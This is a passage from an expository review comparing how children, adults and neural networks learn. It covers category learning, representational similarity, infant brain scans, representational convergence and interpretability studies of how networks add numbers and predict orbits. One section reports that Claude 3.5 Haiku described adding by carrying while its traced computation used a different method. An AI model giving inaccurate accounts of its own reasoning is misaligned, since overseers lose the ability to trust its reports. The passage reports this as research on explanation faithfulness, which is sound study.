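Poor alignment lowered the children's scores by about 20 points overall. The drop was largest for size, and there was no reliable effect on shape. Extra labels did not reliably help the children. The network usually did better with more labels, except on size, where it was already near its best. Alignment affected the network mainly on shape. Its shape score rose from 0.53 to 0.80 as labels increased when the pairs were well aligned, but stayed around 0.60 when they were poorly aligned.

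The scores are not on the same scale, though. A child's score is the share of the six modis that she picked out, with no penalty for other objects she picked by mistake, so a child who called all 12 objects modis would score 1.00. The network's score covers every image, so it would score only 0.50 for labeling everything a modi. The children did not say yes to everything, since they missed about half of the modis in the poorly aligned size categories, but comparing 1.00 with 0.53 probably exaggerates the gap. Each child learned each combination of feature and alignment once, with one of the three numbers of labels, so each of the children's scores in the table is based on only about eight children.

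The network and the children also received different information. When a pair had no label, the network still got a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged together, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The network also went through its training examples 200 times. This extra help makes its advantage on size hard to interpret. The help can't explain why the network did worse than the children on shape, but its lack of experience might, since five-year-olds have spent years looking at objects. Qiu and Leong leave tests of pretrained networks to future work.

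The children may also have done poorly on size even though they could see which objects were big. The experimenter used a noun, and English has few nouns for things that share only their size, so a child who hears "modi" has good reason to look for a shape. Qiu and Leong suggest trying adjectives, which would make the task better suited to children. Experimenters could also easily tell children whether each unlabeled pair belongs together and count their mistaken choices.

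Comparisons within each learner are more reliable because they don't depend on a common scale. Children still learned shape when the alignment was poor, while more labels helped the network learn it only when the alignment was good. A network could match the children's average score and still fail to reproduce this pattern.

### Adults, networks and the generalization lag

In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) matched the conditions more closely, though with adults. They used software that imitates embryonic growth and evolution to create three families of strange solid objects, the Lauz, the Puns and the Eulf. In each of six rounds, participants sorted the same 36 training images and learned after each answer whether it was right. They then sorted 51 images they had never seen, without feedback. Every image appeared for only 0.3 seconds, followed by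 a burst of visual noise, so that people had little time for deliberate reasoning.

Six networks pretrained on ImageNet learned from the same 36 images. The researchers replaced only the output layer of each network, then trained each one further 20 times.

To measure data efficiency, Huber and colleagues divided the rise in test accuracy in each round by 36, the number of training images. People's accuracy on new images rose from 33%, the level expected from guessing, to 75% by the sixth round. In their best rounds, the three older networks averaged 75% and the three newer ones averaged 83%. An earlier abstract, *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks*, said networks sometimes exceeded people. The later version says only that their efficiency was comparable.

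People and networks differed in how far their results on new images trailed their results on the training images. Huber and colleagues call this the generalization lag:

lag = average over rounds of (training accuracy − test accuracy).

They count only the rounds from when a learner first does better than chance in training until its test accuracy starts to fall. If a learner scored 60%, 75% and 90% in training and 50%, 60% and 70% on new images, its lag would be 0.15.

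| Learner | Generalization lag |
|---|---|
| People | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.048 |
| VGG-16 | 0.107 |
| AlexNet | 0.122 |
| ViT | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 |
| EfficientNet | 0.251 (0.256 in the paper's table) |

The lag was not reliably smaller in newer or larger networks. Huber and colleagues conclude that networks first learn details of the training images and only later learn something that applies to new images, while people form general representations from the start.

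The efficiency finding covers only the 36 new images, not the networks' pretraining or the adults' years of seeing. It may also depend on the objects and the models. When Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used other new objects, and models whose early layers were fixed, the models generalized less well than people did from one or a few examples.

The human figures also come from just seven people. Huber and colleagues tested 12 but excluded one who did better than chance from the beginning and four who showed no clear improvement. Leaving out people who failed to learn raises the human average, just as taking each network's best round raises the networks' average. "Comparable efficiency" therefore describes successful human learners and networks measured at their best round.

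A near-zero lag could mean that people generalize immediately, or that they are bad at memorizing pictures. By the end, people got 79% of the training images right, while the networks reached 92% to 96% at their best. People who can't remember individual images do no better on the ones they have seen before, so their lag will be small however they learn. People in the nonsense-word experiment did learn individual exceptions, but each word came up 44 times when the words were evenly spaced, whereas each training image here came up six times, for 0.3 seconds each time. In the last round, people were almost four percentage points better on the training images than on new ones, which may be the beginning of a lag.

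In Firestone's terms, Huber and colleagues limited people as machines are limited, by giving them still pictures and a correction after every answer, but they did not limit the networks' ability to memorize. They tried only one set of training settings, and they say that others need testing, along with other objects and networks pretrained on more human-like images. There seems to be no independent replication so far, since *Contrasting learning dynamics*, from September 2024, is by the same three researchers. A replication could give people enough practice to match the networks' accuracy on the training images, then compare how both do on new ones.

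## Whether similar learning produces similar representations

Two learners can give every new animal the same label and still represent the animals differently. Their representations are hard to compare directly, because a network may turn a picture into 512 numbers while a brain scan measures activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue, and nobody knows which number should be matched with which block. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by measuring differences only within each system. Researchers show both systems the same items, make a table for each system of how much its responses to every pair of items differ, and then correlate the two tables.

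Here is a case with a cat, a dog and a car, where a higher number means a bigger difference:

| Pair | System A | Rank in A | System B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

Researchers often correlate the ranks, since the two systems may use different scales. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, then

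rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

Both systems represent the cat and the dog as the most similar pair, but they differ in which of the two is less like the car. With only three pairs, a correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence of similarity, because half of all possible rankings would give a correlation at least that high. A set of 36 pictures has 630 pairs, so the same correlation would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

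### Similarity judgments and image networks

Researchers can also build the table for people without a brain scanner, by asking them how similar things are. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, had more than 1,200 people rate the similarity of pairs of photographs from 0 to 10. There were six sets of 120 photographs, and each of the 7,140 pairs in a set got ten ratings. The researchers compared four ImageNet classifiers with these ratings, and VGG came closest in every set.

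| Photographs | Variation in ratings that VGG explained | After reweighting | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

This was a good result for networks that had never been trained on similarity judgments. But when Peterson and colleagues arranged the animals in a tree by similarity, people's ratings produced sensible groups and the network's representations did not.

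The third column shows what happened when they let each of the network's features count more or less:

similarity of i and j = Σ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ,

where fᵢₖ is photograph i's value on feature k and wₖ is the feature's weight. Suppose a network has one feature for being green and another for being an animal. A lizard has the values (2, 1), a leaf (2, 0) and a brown dog (0, 1). With both weights at 1, the lizard's similarity is 4 to the leaf and 1 to the dog. With weights of 0.1 and 2, it is 0.4 to the leaf and 2 to the dog. The network had the information needed to group the animals, but it gave that information too little weight.

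The reweighted figures in the table come from tests on photographs that were not used to fit the weights. A looser test, which held back only pairs of photographs rather than the photographs themselves, gave higher figures, from 0.52 to 0.84. Weights from one set of photographs transferred badly to others. Weights for animals explained just 2% of the variation for furniture, though weights from all six sets together did much better. Peterson and colleagues compare the weights to attention, which would explain why different kinds of object need different weights.

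Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, looked more closely at the missing groups. They showed people and networks three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Some trios came from broadly different categories, some from within one category, and the rest tested the boundary between categories. Random guessing would match people's most common answer a third of the time.

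| Comparison | Networks before alignment | After alignment | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70% to 94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The networks were trained to tell categories apart and did this well, but one standard classifier barely beat guessing on broad comparisons. It represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their texture, color or background. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that networks capture similarity among close relatives such as dog breeds, but the scores they report for fine comparisons suggest that most networks did only moderately well at this too.

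To align the networks with people, the researchers first adjusted a large network's representations to predict human choices from an existing collection. They used this "teacher" to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters and choose the odd one out in many new trios, then trained other networks to make similar choices. Afterwards, the networks represented lizards as more similar to other animals. On broad comparisons, they matched the majority answer more often than people agreed with one another, which is possible because individuals often depart from the majority. They also improved at learning a category from a single labeled picture in 32 of 40 comparisons.

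Aligned networks can therefore hold something like people's broad categories, but this does not show that networks and children learn them in the same way, because the researchers had supplied human judgments. Ordinary training may fail to produce these categories because of its labels. In Saxe and colleagues' theory, a deep network learns to separate animals from plants first because animals share many properties. A classifier's labels contain no such overlap. "Dalmatian" is as different from "poodle" as it is from "teapot," so the network has to get any broader grouping from the pictures. Learning from text as well did not fully solve this, since two Gemini models did about as well as the better image networks, or slightly better, but worse than the aligned ones.

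### Categories in the brains of two-month-olds

Adults could have learned their broad categories from language and school. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), the study that recruited 130 two-month-olds, looked for these categories in babies. The babies lay awake in the scanner while pictures from 12 categories, three per category, grew larger above them. After discarding scans with too much movement, the researchers had data from 101 babies at two months, 44 at nine months and 17 adults.

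They concentrated on the ventral visual cortex, a set of regions on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognize objects. The two-month-olds' table of similarities correlated with the adults' at 0.58, and the nine-month-olds' at 0.65. The researchers also tested whether the babies' brains separated animals from other things, after controlling for the objects' size, elongation, color and compactness. The correlation with this division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The two-month-olds' brains distinguished the 12 narrower categories about as well as they distinguished animals from other things, so broad distinctions did not clearly come first. The order might have been visible at a younger age, but the researchers did not scan the babies before two months.

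The babies' brains may have been responding to what animals look like rather than to the category "animal". In every age group, the response to a rubber duck grouped with the responses to real animals, as one would expect if the grouping depended on appearance. The four features the researchers controlled for also don't include texture, which differs a great deal between squirrels and shopping carts.

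O'Doherty and colleagues then compared the babies' table with those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, before and after training. The trained network matched better at every age, so the babies' brains represent features that a network can learn from pictures. But this does not show that the babies learned those features. Evolution could have built them in because they help in recognizing things, just as training produces them in a network because they lower the loss.

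Two months may be enough time to learn this. A baby that age has been awake for several hundred hours, or more than a million seconds, and AlexNet was trained on about 1.2 million pictures. But a young baby's vision is blurry, with poor color, and what it sees varies little. O'Doherty and colleagues leave the question open and suggest a mixture, in which the brain starts with a rough ability to separate categories and experience fills in the details. The result is compatible with the idea, proposed by the study's senior author, Cusack, that infants spend their helpless months in something like pretraining. It would also be compatible with babies being born with most of the structure.

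The same scans might help to separate these explanations. Of the 130 babies, 29 were born early. The researchers scheduled each scan by the baby's due date, so at the same corrected age, a premature baby has had more weeks of seeing than a full-term one. If experience builds the categories, the premature babies should be ahead, unless prematurity itself slows their development. O'Doherty and colleagues plan to compare the groups.

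The type of training did not matter much. A version of AlexNet trained without labels matched the babies in much the same way as one trained with a label on every picture, although some layers of the version without labels fitted babies better than they fitted adults. Two-month-olds get no labels, so the network trained with labels reached a baby-like representation by using information that babies don't have.

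### Whether all networks converge

Perhaps the type of training matters so little because learners that study the same world come to represent it in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on one statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people and treats brain activity, images and text as projections of the same underlying world. If that is right, we should expect a child and a network to form similar representations, however each learns.

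Whether networks converge depends on how researchers measure similarity. The original evidence came from neighbor overlap, which measures how far two systems give each item the same nearest neighbors. In the example with the cat, dog and car, both systems make the cat and the dog each other's nearest neighbor, but the car's nearest neighbor is the dog in system A and the cat in system B, so the overlap is two out of three. Two systems with high overlap can still differ greatly in how their larger groups relate to one another.

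In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenged the claim by correcting similarity scores for chance agreement. After this correction, neighbor overlap still grew with network size, but the growth in centered kernel alignment, which takes all pairs of items into account, mostly disappeared. This suggests that as networks get larger, their representations become more alike in which items are close neighbors, but not in the overall arrangement.

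Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the growth, because of how it treats the best score among many layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that some of the overall structure converges, but that the convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on actual distances. Muttenthaler and colleagues' image networks are also a problem for a strong version of the hypothesis, because those trained with different objectives had quite dissimilar representations until the researchers aligned them with people.

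A similarity score also needs a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models were more similar to one another than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612). It concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared design and shared data and is not evidence of a common model of reality. The scores don't justify so strong a conclusion. Untrained networks may be similar for trivial reasons, and training could replace that similarity with a smaller one that reflects something they have learned. Shared patterns in the data are also hard to distinguish from a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data.

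*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection. Suppose a network's internal state becomes active for pictures of dogs, and every dog in the pictures is on grass. The state's activity correlates equally well with dogs and with dogs on grass, so the correlation can't show which of the two the state represents. Two networks could share this state without either having a concept of dogs.

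### The argument from match

Many comparisons of people and networks rely, openly or not, on the following argument:

1. The network's answers or representations correlate with people's.
2. If a model correlates with human behavior or brain activity, it does what people do.
3. Therefore, the network does what people do.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the second premise. They think its converse is much more reasonable: if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. But inferring from the correlation that the model does what people do is a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. In their example, two clocks look identical and show the same time, but one runs on clockwork and the other is digital, so someone who took the digital clock apart would learn nothing about gears.

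They also point out that researchers ignore the second premise when it is inconvenient. That premise implies that a network can correlate with human data only if it does what people do. Yet invisible changes to a picture, like those that made a network call a cat a dog, can fool networks that correlate well. Researchers usually conclude that the network needs improving, but still treat the correlation as evidence.

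Few scientists would defend the argument as a strict deduction, and Guest and Martin accept that a cautious "may" makes it more reasonable. A match is stronger evidence the less likely it would be if the two systems worked differently. Suppose 90% of networks that used people's procedure would match human data this well, and so would 60% of networks that used another procedure. The match then multiplies the odds of a shared procedure by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6). If 3% of the other networks would match, it multiplies the odds by 30.

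Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that the representations of very different systems often match. Their best example is an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, who added a small patch of pixels to each photograph in a position that indicated its category. Networks learned to rely on the patch. The researchers then placed the patches close together for categories that macaque monkeys represent as similar. Under representational similarity analysis, a network that relied on the patches now matched the monkeys' visual cortex about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

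This is possible because the analysis compares distances regardless of what produces them. In ordinary photographs, shape, texture and background go together, so a network that uses texture could match a person who uses shape. The experimenters placed the artificial patches with the monkey data in mind, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. But Bowers and colleagues add that networks with very different designs predict brain activity about equally well, and that even untrained networks often predict it reasonably well.

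Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test networks with experiments that change one feature at a time, instead of ranking models by how well they predict responses to a large set of pictures. They say networks explain almost none of the findings psychologists have made this way. They also doubt that human vision evolved mainly to classify pictures, which is what most of these networks are trained to do.

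### The modelers' replies

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, answer that no better model is available. They want models that can take any photograph as input and make testable predictions about it. Bowers and colleagues name alternatives, such as a theory that people recognize objects from simple parts, but models based on that theory can't process photographs. DiCarlo and colleagues think that explaining one illusion or effect at a time, with specially made pictures, will never produce a theory of vision.

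They had also started turning the psychological findings into tests for networks. In one test, on how people perceive shape, some networks' results already fell within the human range. Two other studies on Bowers and colleagues' list had no human data for comparison, and three measured things that networks had no standard way of predicting, such as reaction times. So the claim that networks explain almost nothing partly reflects the fact that nobody had yet run some of the tests.

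Other modelers concede more. Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, list many tasks on which current networks fail but expect progress, since some networks now rely on shape much as people do. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that networks often reach human accuracy using strategies unlike those of people, and report that this problem worsens as networks grow. They recommend different data and learning algorithms.

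The replies make a good case for continuing to use networks as models of vision. They do not support the argument from match, because the best available model of a system may still work differently from it. It is also unclear what should count against a model. For example, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues ask in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021) whether a good model should fall for the same visual illusions as people. The answer depends on which human abilities the model is supposed to explain.

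Experiments that change one feature at a time are better evidence than a benchmark score, but they can also mislead. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that networks and people responded the same way when researchers changed the strength of the signal in a picture. It suggests that this similarity might have come from the pictures themselves rather than from a shared mechanism.

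### Marr's levels

In the 1970s, the vision scientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level is the task the system performs. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, including the representations it uses, and the implementation level is the hardware that runs the procedure. Two clocks, for example, can perform the same task by different procedures and on different hardware.

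A child and an image classifier have different hardware, which could affect how they learn, as the difficulty of sending errors backwards through biological neurons shows. Their tasks also overlap only in part, because both sort animals into categories, but the child also has to reach for them, avoid them and guess what they will do next.

Similar representations are only weak evidence of similar learning procedures, because a shared task can also produce them. Any system that separates cats from cars will tend to represent two cats as closer together than a cat and a car. Even networks that match people equally well can be organized differently. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, the best match to people was in the last layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of transformers trained on pictures with text. *MAME* found that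 people and networks agreed fairly well on the high-level features of a picture but not on early visual processing.

*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* notes that Poggio himself later questioned whether the levels can be separated, since the hardware and the training method may influence which procedure a system ends up with. The distinction still helps in interpreting claims that a network "sees like a child." Most of the evidence for such claims is about the task or a stage in the procedure, but the word "like" covers all three levels.

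### What can be learned and what children learn

Training a network can prove that something is learnable. AlexNet's match with the babies shows that a learner can develop features like theirs from photographs, without built-in knowledge of cats or trees. The network trained on Sam's recordings showed that a learner can link some words to objects from those recordings. Such results refute the claim that the ability must be innate because experience contains too little information. However, the proof covers only a learner with the network's design and examples, and babies don't see a million well-chosen photographs as AlexNet did.

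To show that children do learn something in this way, researchers need evidence that changing a child's experience changes the result as the model predicts. This kind of evidence is easy to get for networks. Another commentary in the same exchange as DiCarlo and colleagues' describes work by de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), who found human-like color categories in a network trained to recognize objects but not in one trained to classify scenes. The color categories in those networks therefore depended on learning about objects. The same might be true of people, but researchers can't test this by raising a child to classify only scenes.

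Researchers could use the differences that already exist between children. They could train a separate network on head-camera video from each of many babies, scan the babies' brains, and check whether each network matches its own baby better than it matches the other babies. The scans may have to improve first, because O'Doherty and colleagues found that a baby's representations at two months were no more like her own at nine months than like another baby's.

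## What a trained network computes when it reasons

Learning from examples doesn't determine a learner's mechanism, the steps that turn an input into an answer. So even if neural networks and people learned in the same way, it wouldn't follow that they reason in the same way. People who claim that networks reason as people do often infer it from the fact that networks, like children, learn from examples.

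Two mechanisms that produce the same outputs have the same average loss, even if one multiplies 17 by 24 and the other retrieves the stored answer, 408. In Marr's terms, they perform the same task with different algorithms.

The weights that a training run produces depend on the network's design, its starting weights and any penalty on large weights, as well as on the examples. The phrase "learned from examples" leaves out those other factors, so using it to infer what the network computes is at best a guess, which researchers have to check by looking inside the network.

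### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A language model's units are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers used a "replacement model," which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains. The replacement model imitates parts of the original network with 30 million features. Each feature is active for relatively few inputs and often has a recognizable meaning, such as "ends in 9." The researchers could then trace which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

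For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel.

| Path | Input features | Combining feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer by itself, because the estimate of 92 is 3 too low, and 85 and 105 also end in 5. Only 95 ends in 5 and is close to 92. Since numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, this method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. It doesn't need to carry a 1 into the tens column, because the estimate already accounts for the tens.

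When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced its computation in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. In this case, at least, the model's explanation is not evidence that it adds the way a pupil does.

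The last-digit features were also active outside arithmetic exercises. One was active in a list of references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes are numbered from about 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9," the predicted year changed to 1998, so the model had evidently learned something more general than a list of sums.

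Other networks add in other ways. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes small transformers that split the addition of long numbers into a separate stream for each digit, which is closer to the school procedure. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out how one such network added six-digit numbers. They copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network reused the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

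### How children add

It is fairer to compare these networks with real children than with an ideal pupil who always carries the 1. In *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies*, the developmental psychologist Robert Siegler (1987) studied how children from kindergarten to second grade solved simple additions. Sometimes they remembered the answer. At other times they counted everything from one, counted up from the larger number ("seven, eight, nine" for 3 + 6), or broke the problem into easier ones. Most of them used several of these strategies, so a child who remembers one sum may count out the next.

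Siegler also showed that averaging can hide this. When he averaged over all the problems, the children's solution times fitted the theory that they always counted up from the larger number, but the children reported doing so on only about a third of the problems. The times supported their reports, because they fitted the theory much better on the problems where children said they had counted this way. Averaging over a network's responses could likewise make several mechanisms look like one.

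In addition to these strategies, people are taught procedures such as carrying. The parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku's method are also familiar. Most adults have memorized that 6 + 9 is 15, and someone checking a bill for 36 and 59 might reject a total of 94 because of its last digit and 195 because of its size. Combining an estimate with a last digit instead of carrying seems unusual. So the model's method partly overlaps with people's methods, and there is no single human way of adding to compare it with.

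### Addition on a clock face

Researchers can work out nearly the whole mechanism of a small enough network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, in this case adding on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

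It represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by combining their angles. On an ordinary clock, where 10 + 3 is 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The method then works as follows:

1. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. These are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3.
2. It combines them according to two trigonometric identities, in which a and b are the two angles:

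   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

   An angle with this cosine and sine is 30°, or 1 o'clock.
3. It scores every possible answer, with angle c, according to a third identity:

   cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

The score is 1 for 1 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 o'clock and −1 for 7 o'clock. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

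On a clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbors 0.998, so the scores would barely separate them. The network widens the gap by using five circles at once. Each circle arranges the numbers differently, so adding 1 moves 14 places around one circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places around the others. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the next number about −2.

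Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. The network did no better than guessing without the five key frequencies, which correspond to the five circles, but slightly better than before without the other 95% of frequencies. *Clustering and Alignment* compares the network's method to the way people read a clock. Both use a circle, but people don't multiply sines and cosines to work out when a three-hour meeting will end.

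Earlier in its training, the same network had quickly memorized the answers to all the training sums, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The trigonometric method had been forming gradually before then, and the jump came while a penalty on large weights was removing the memorized answers. The network therefore had a perfect training score both when it was memorizing and when it was calculating. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that memorizing and the trigonometric method are the only two kinds of solution that matter much for the loss on this task.

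The circle may come from the task. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) predicts it from the symmetry of modular addition, and makes similar predictions for related tasks. For multiplication, the numbers should go around the circle in the order given by the powers of one number. On a clock that restarts at 7, the powers of 3 put the numbers 1 to 6 in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their positions, counted from zero. For example, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3, so their product is at position 5, which holds 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 is 12, which is 5 more than 7. A person and a network could therefore both use a circle just because they are doing the same task.

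### The Clock and the Pizza

Small changes to a network's design may change how it adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a clock with 59 hours, using a fixed set of examples. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. This method relies on attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others, to multiply the two numbers' values. When they held attention constant, the network still learned the task, but by a different method, which they call the Pizza.

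The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is at an angle of 15° around the center. For 6 and 7, which also add to 1, it is at 195°, directly opposite. Both midpoints are on the same line through the center, and doubling either angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the clock face into slices.

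Opposite numbers are a problem for this method. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The scores for the two methods show the general pattern:

Clock score = cos(a + b − c)

Pizza score = |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 10 + 3 and 6 + 7. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. Using several circles made up for these low scores. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

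Even these two methods may not cover most networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained represented numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not establish how those networks add.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different. In hundreds of trained networks, they looked at all the units that share a frequency together instead of one at a time. They also examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one for each method. The units in the supposed Clock network formed the same filled disc as those in the Pizza network, the shape produced by adding pairs of points on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both designs use a single algorithm and that the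 Clock doesn't arise in practice. A third design formed a doughnut-shaped surface, but they place it in the same family because the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut.

How much this matters depends on how closely two mechanisms must match to count as the same. The argument also assumes that each unit's response to the numbers follows a regular wave, so it's unclear whether it extends to the networks without circles. Either way, the change from memorizing to calculating shows that one set of examples can support different mechanisms. Even if every network added by the same method, researchers would still have to show that people use it.

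### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the law that generated its examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

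The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. The researchers trained the network further to output forces, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit what it produced. On five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance made no difference at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

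This shows that accurate predictions are not enough evidence that a learner has recovered the process behind its examples. People can also predict accurately without knowing that process. Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with a force, and children learn to catch a ball without knowing any law of motion.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure largely to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word. The network started with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues gave their networks actual coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use and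 tested how well a simple formula could calculate the force, or the shape of the orbit's ellipse, from the network's internal state.

| Past positions available | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse's shape explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

The laws of motion suggest why. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

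If a planet has moved from 3 to 5, it would next be at 7 without any force. If it will instead be at 6.8, the 0.2 difference is due to gravity. A network that receives only two positions has to work out this correction, which depends on the force. A network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. The networks that received more past positions were also more accurate, because noise in any one position mattered less.

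Changing one setting therefore led networks trained with the same rule on the same kind of orbits to form different internal representations. Liu and colleagues could read the force from a network's internal state, which shows that the information is there but not that the network uses it to make predictions. They also used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues did, and a different test. Their explanation for the earlier failure is plausible, but they have not shown that their networks would pass the test that the earlier one failed.

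### Which regularities training rewards

The trend-finding view explains part of what these networks learned. A network can learn a regularity only if the examples contain it, and training favors the regularities that lower the loss. In the original orbit experiment, the loss measured errors in position, not force, so it isn't surprising that the network learned to predict positions without learning a usable law of force.

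Vafa and colleagues found another example with the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it further to output the state of the board. When it got the board wrong, its version often still had the same legal moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded the network for predicting legal next moves, so confusing two boards with the same legal moves made little difference to its predictions.

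But the view leaves out which mechanism the network forms. "It found the pattern in the sums" is equally true of a network that uses the Clock, one that uses the Pizza and a language model that combines an estimate with a last digit. Besides Goodman's problem that many functions fit the same examples, many mechanisms can compute the same function. Identifying the mechanism requires facts about the learner, such as how its attention works or how many past positions it can use, and usually an inspection of the trained network as well. Developers don't know the mechanism in advance. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research, acknowledges that models learn their own strategies during training and that the company doesn't understand how they do most of what they do.

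### Intermediate steps and planning

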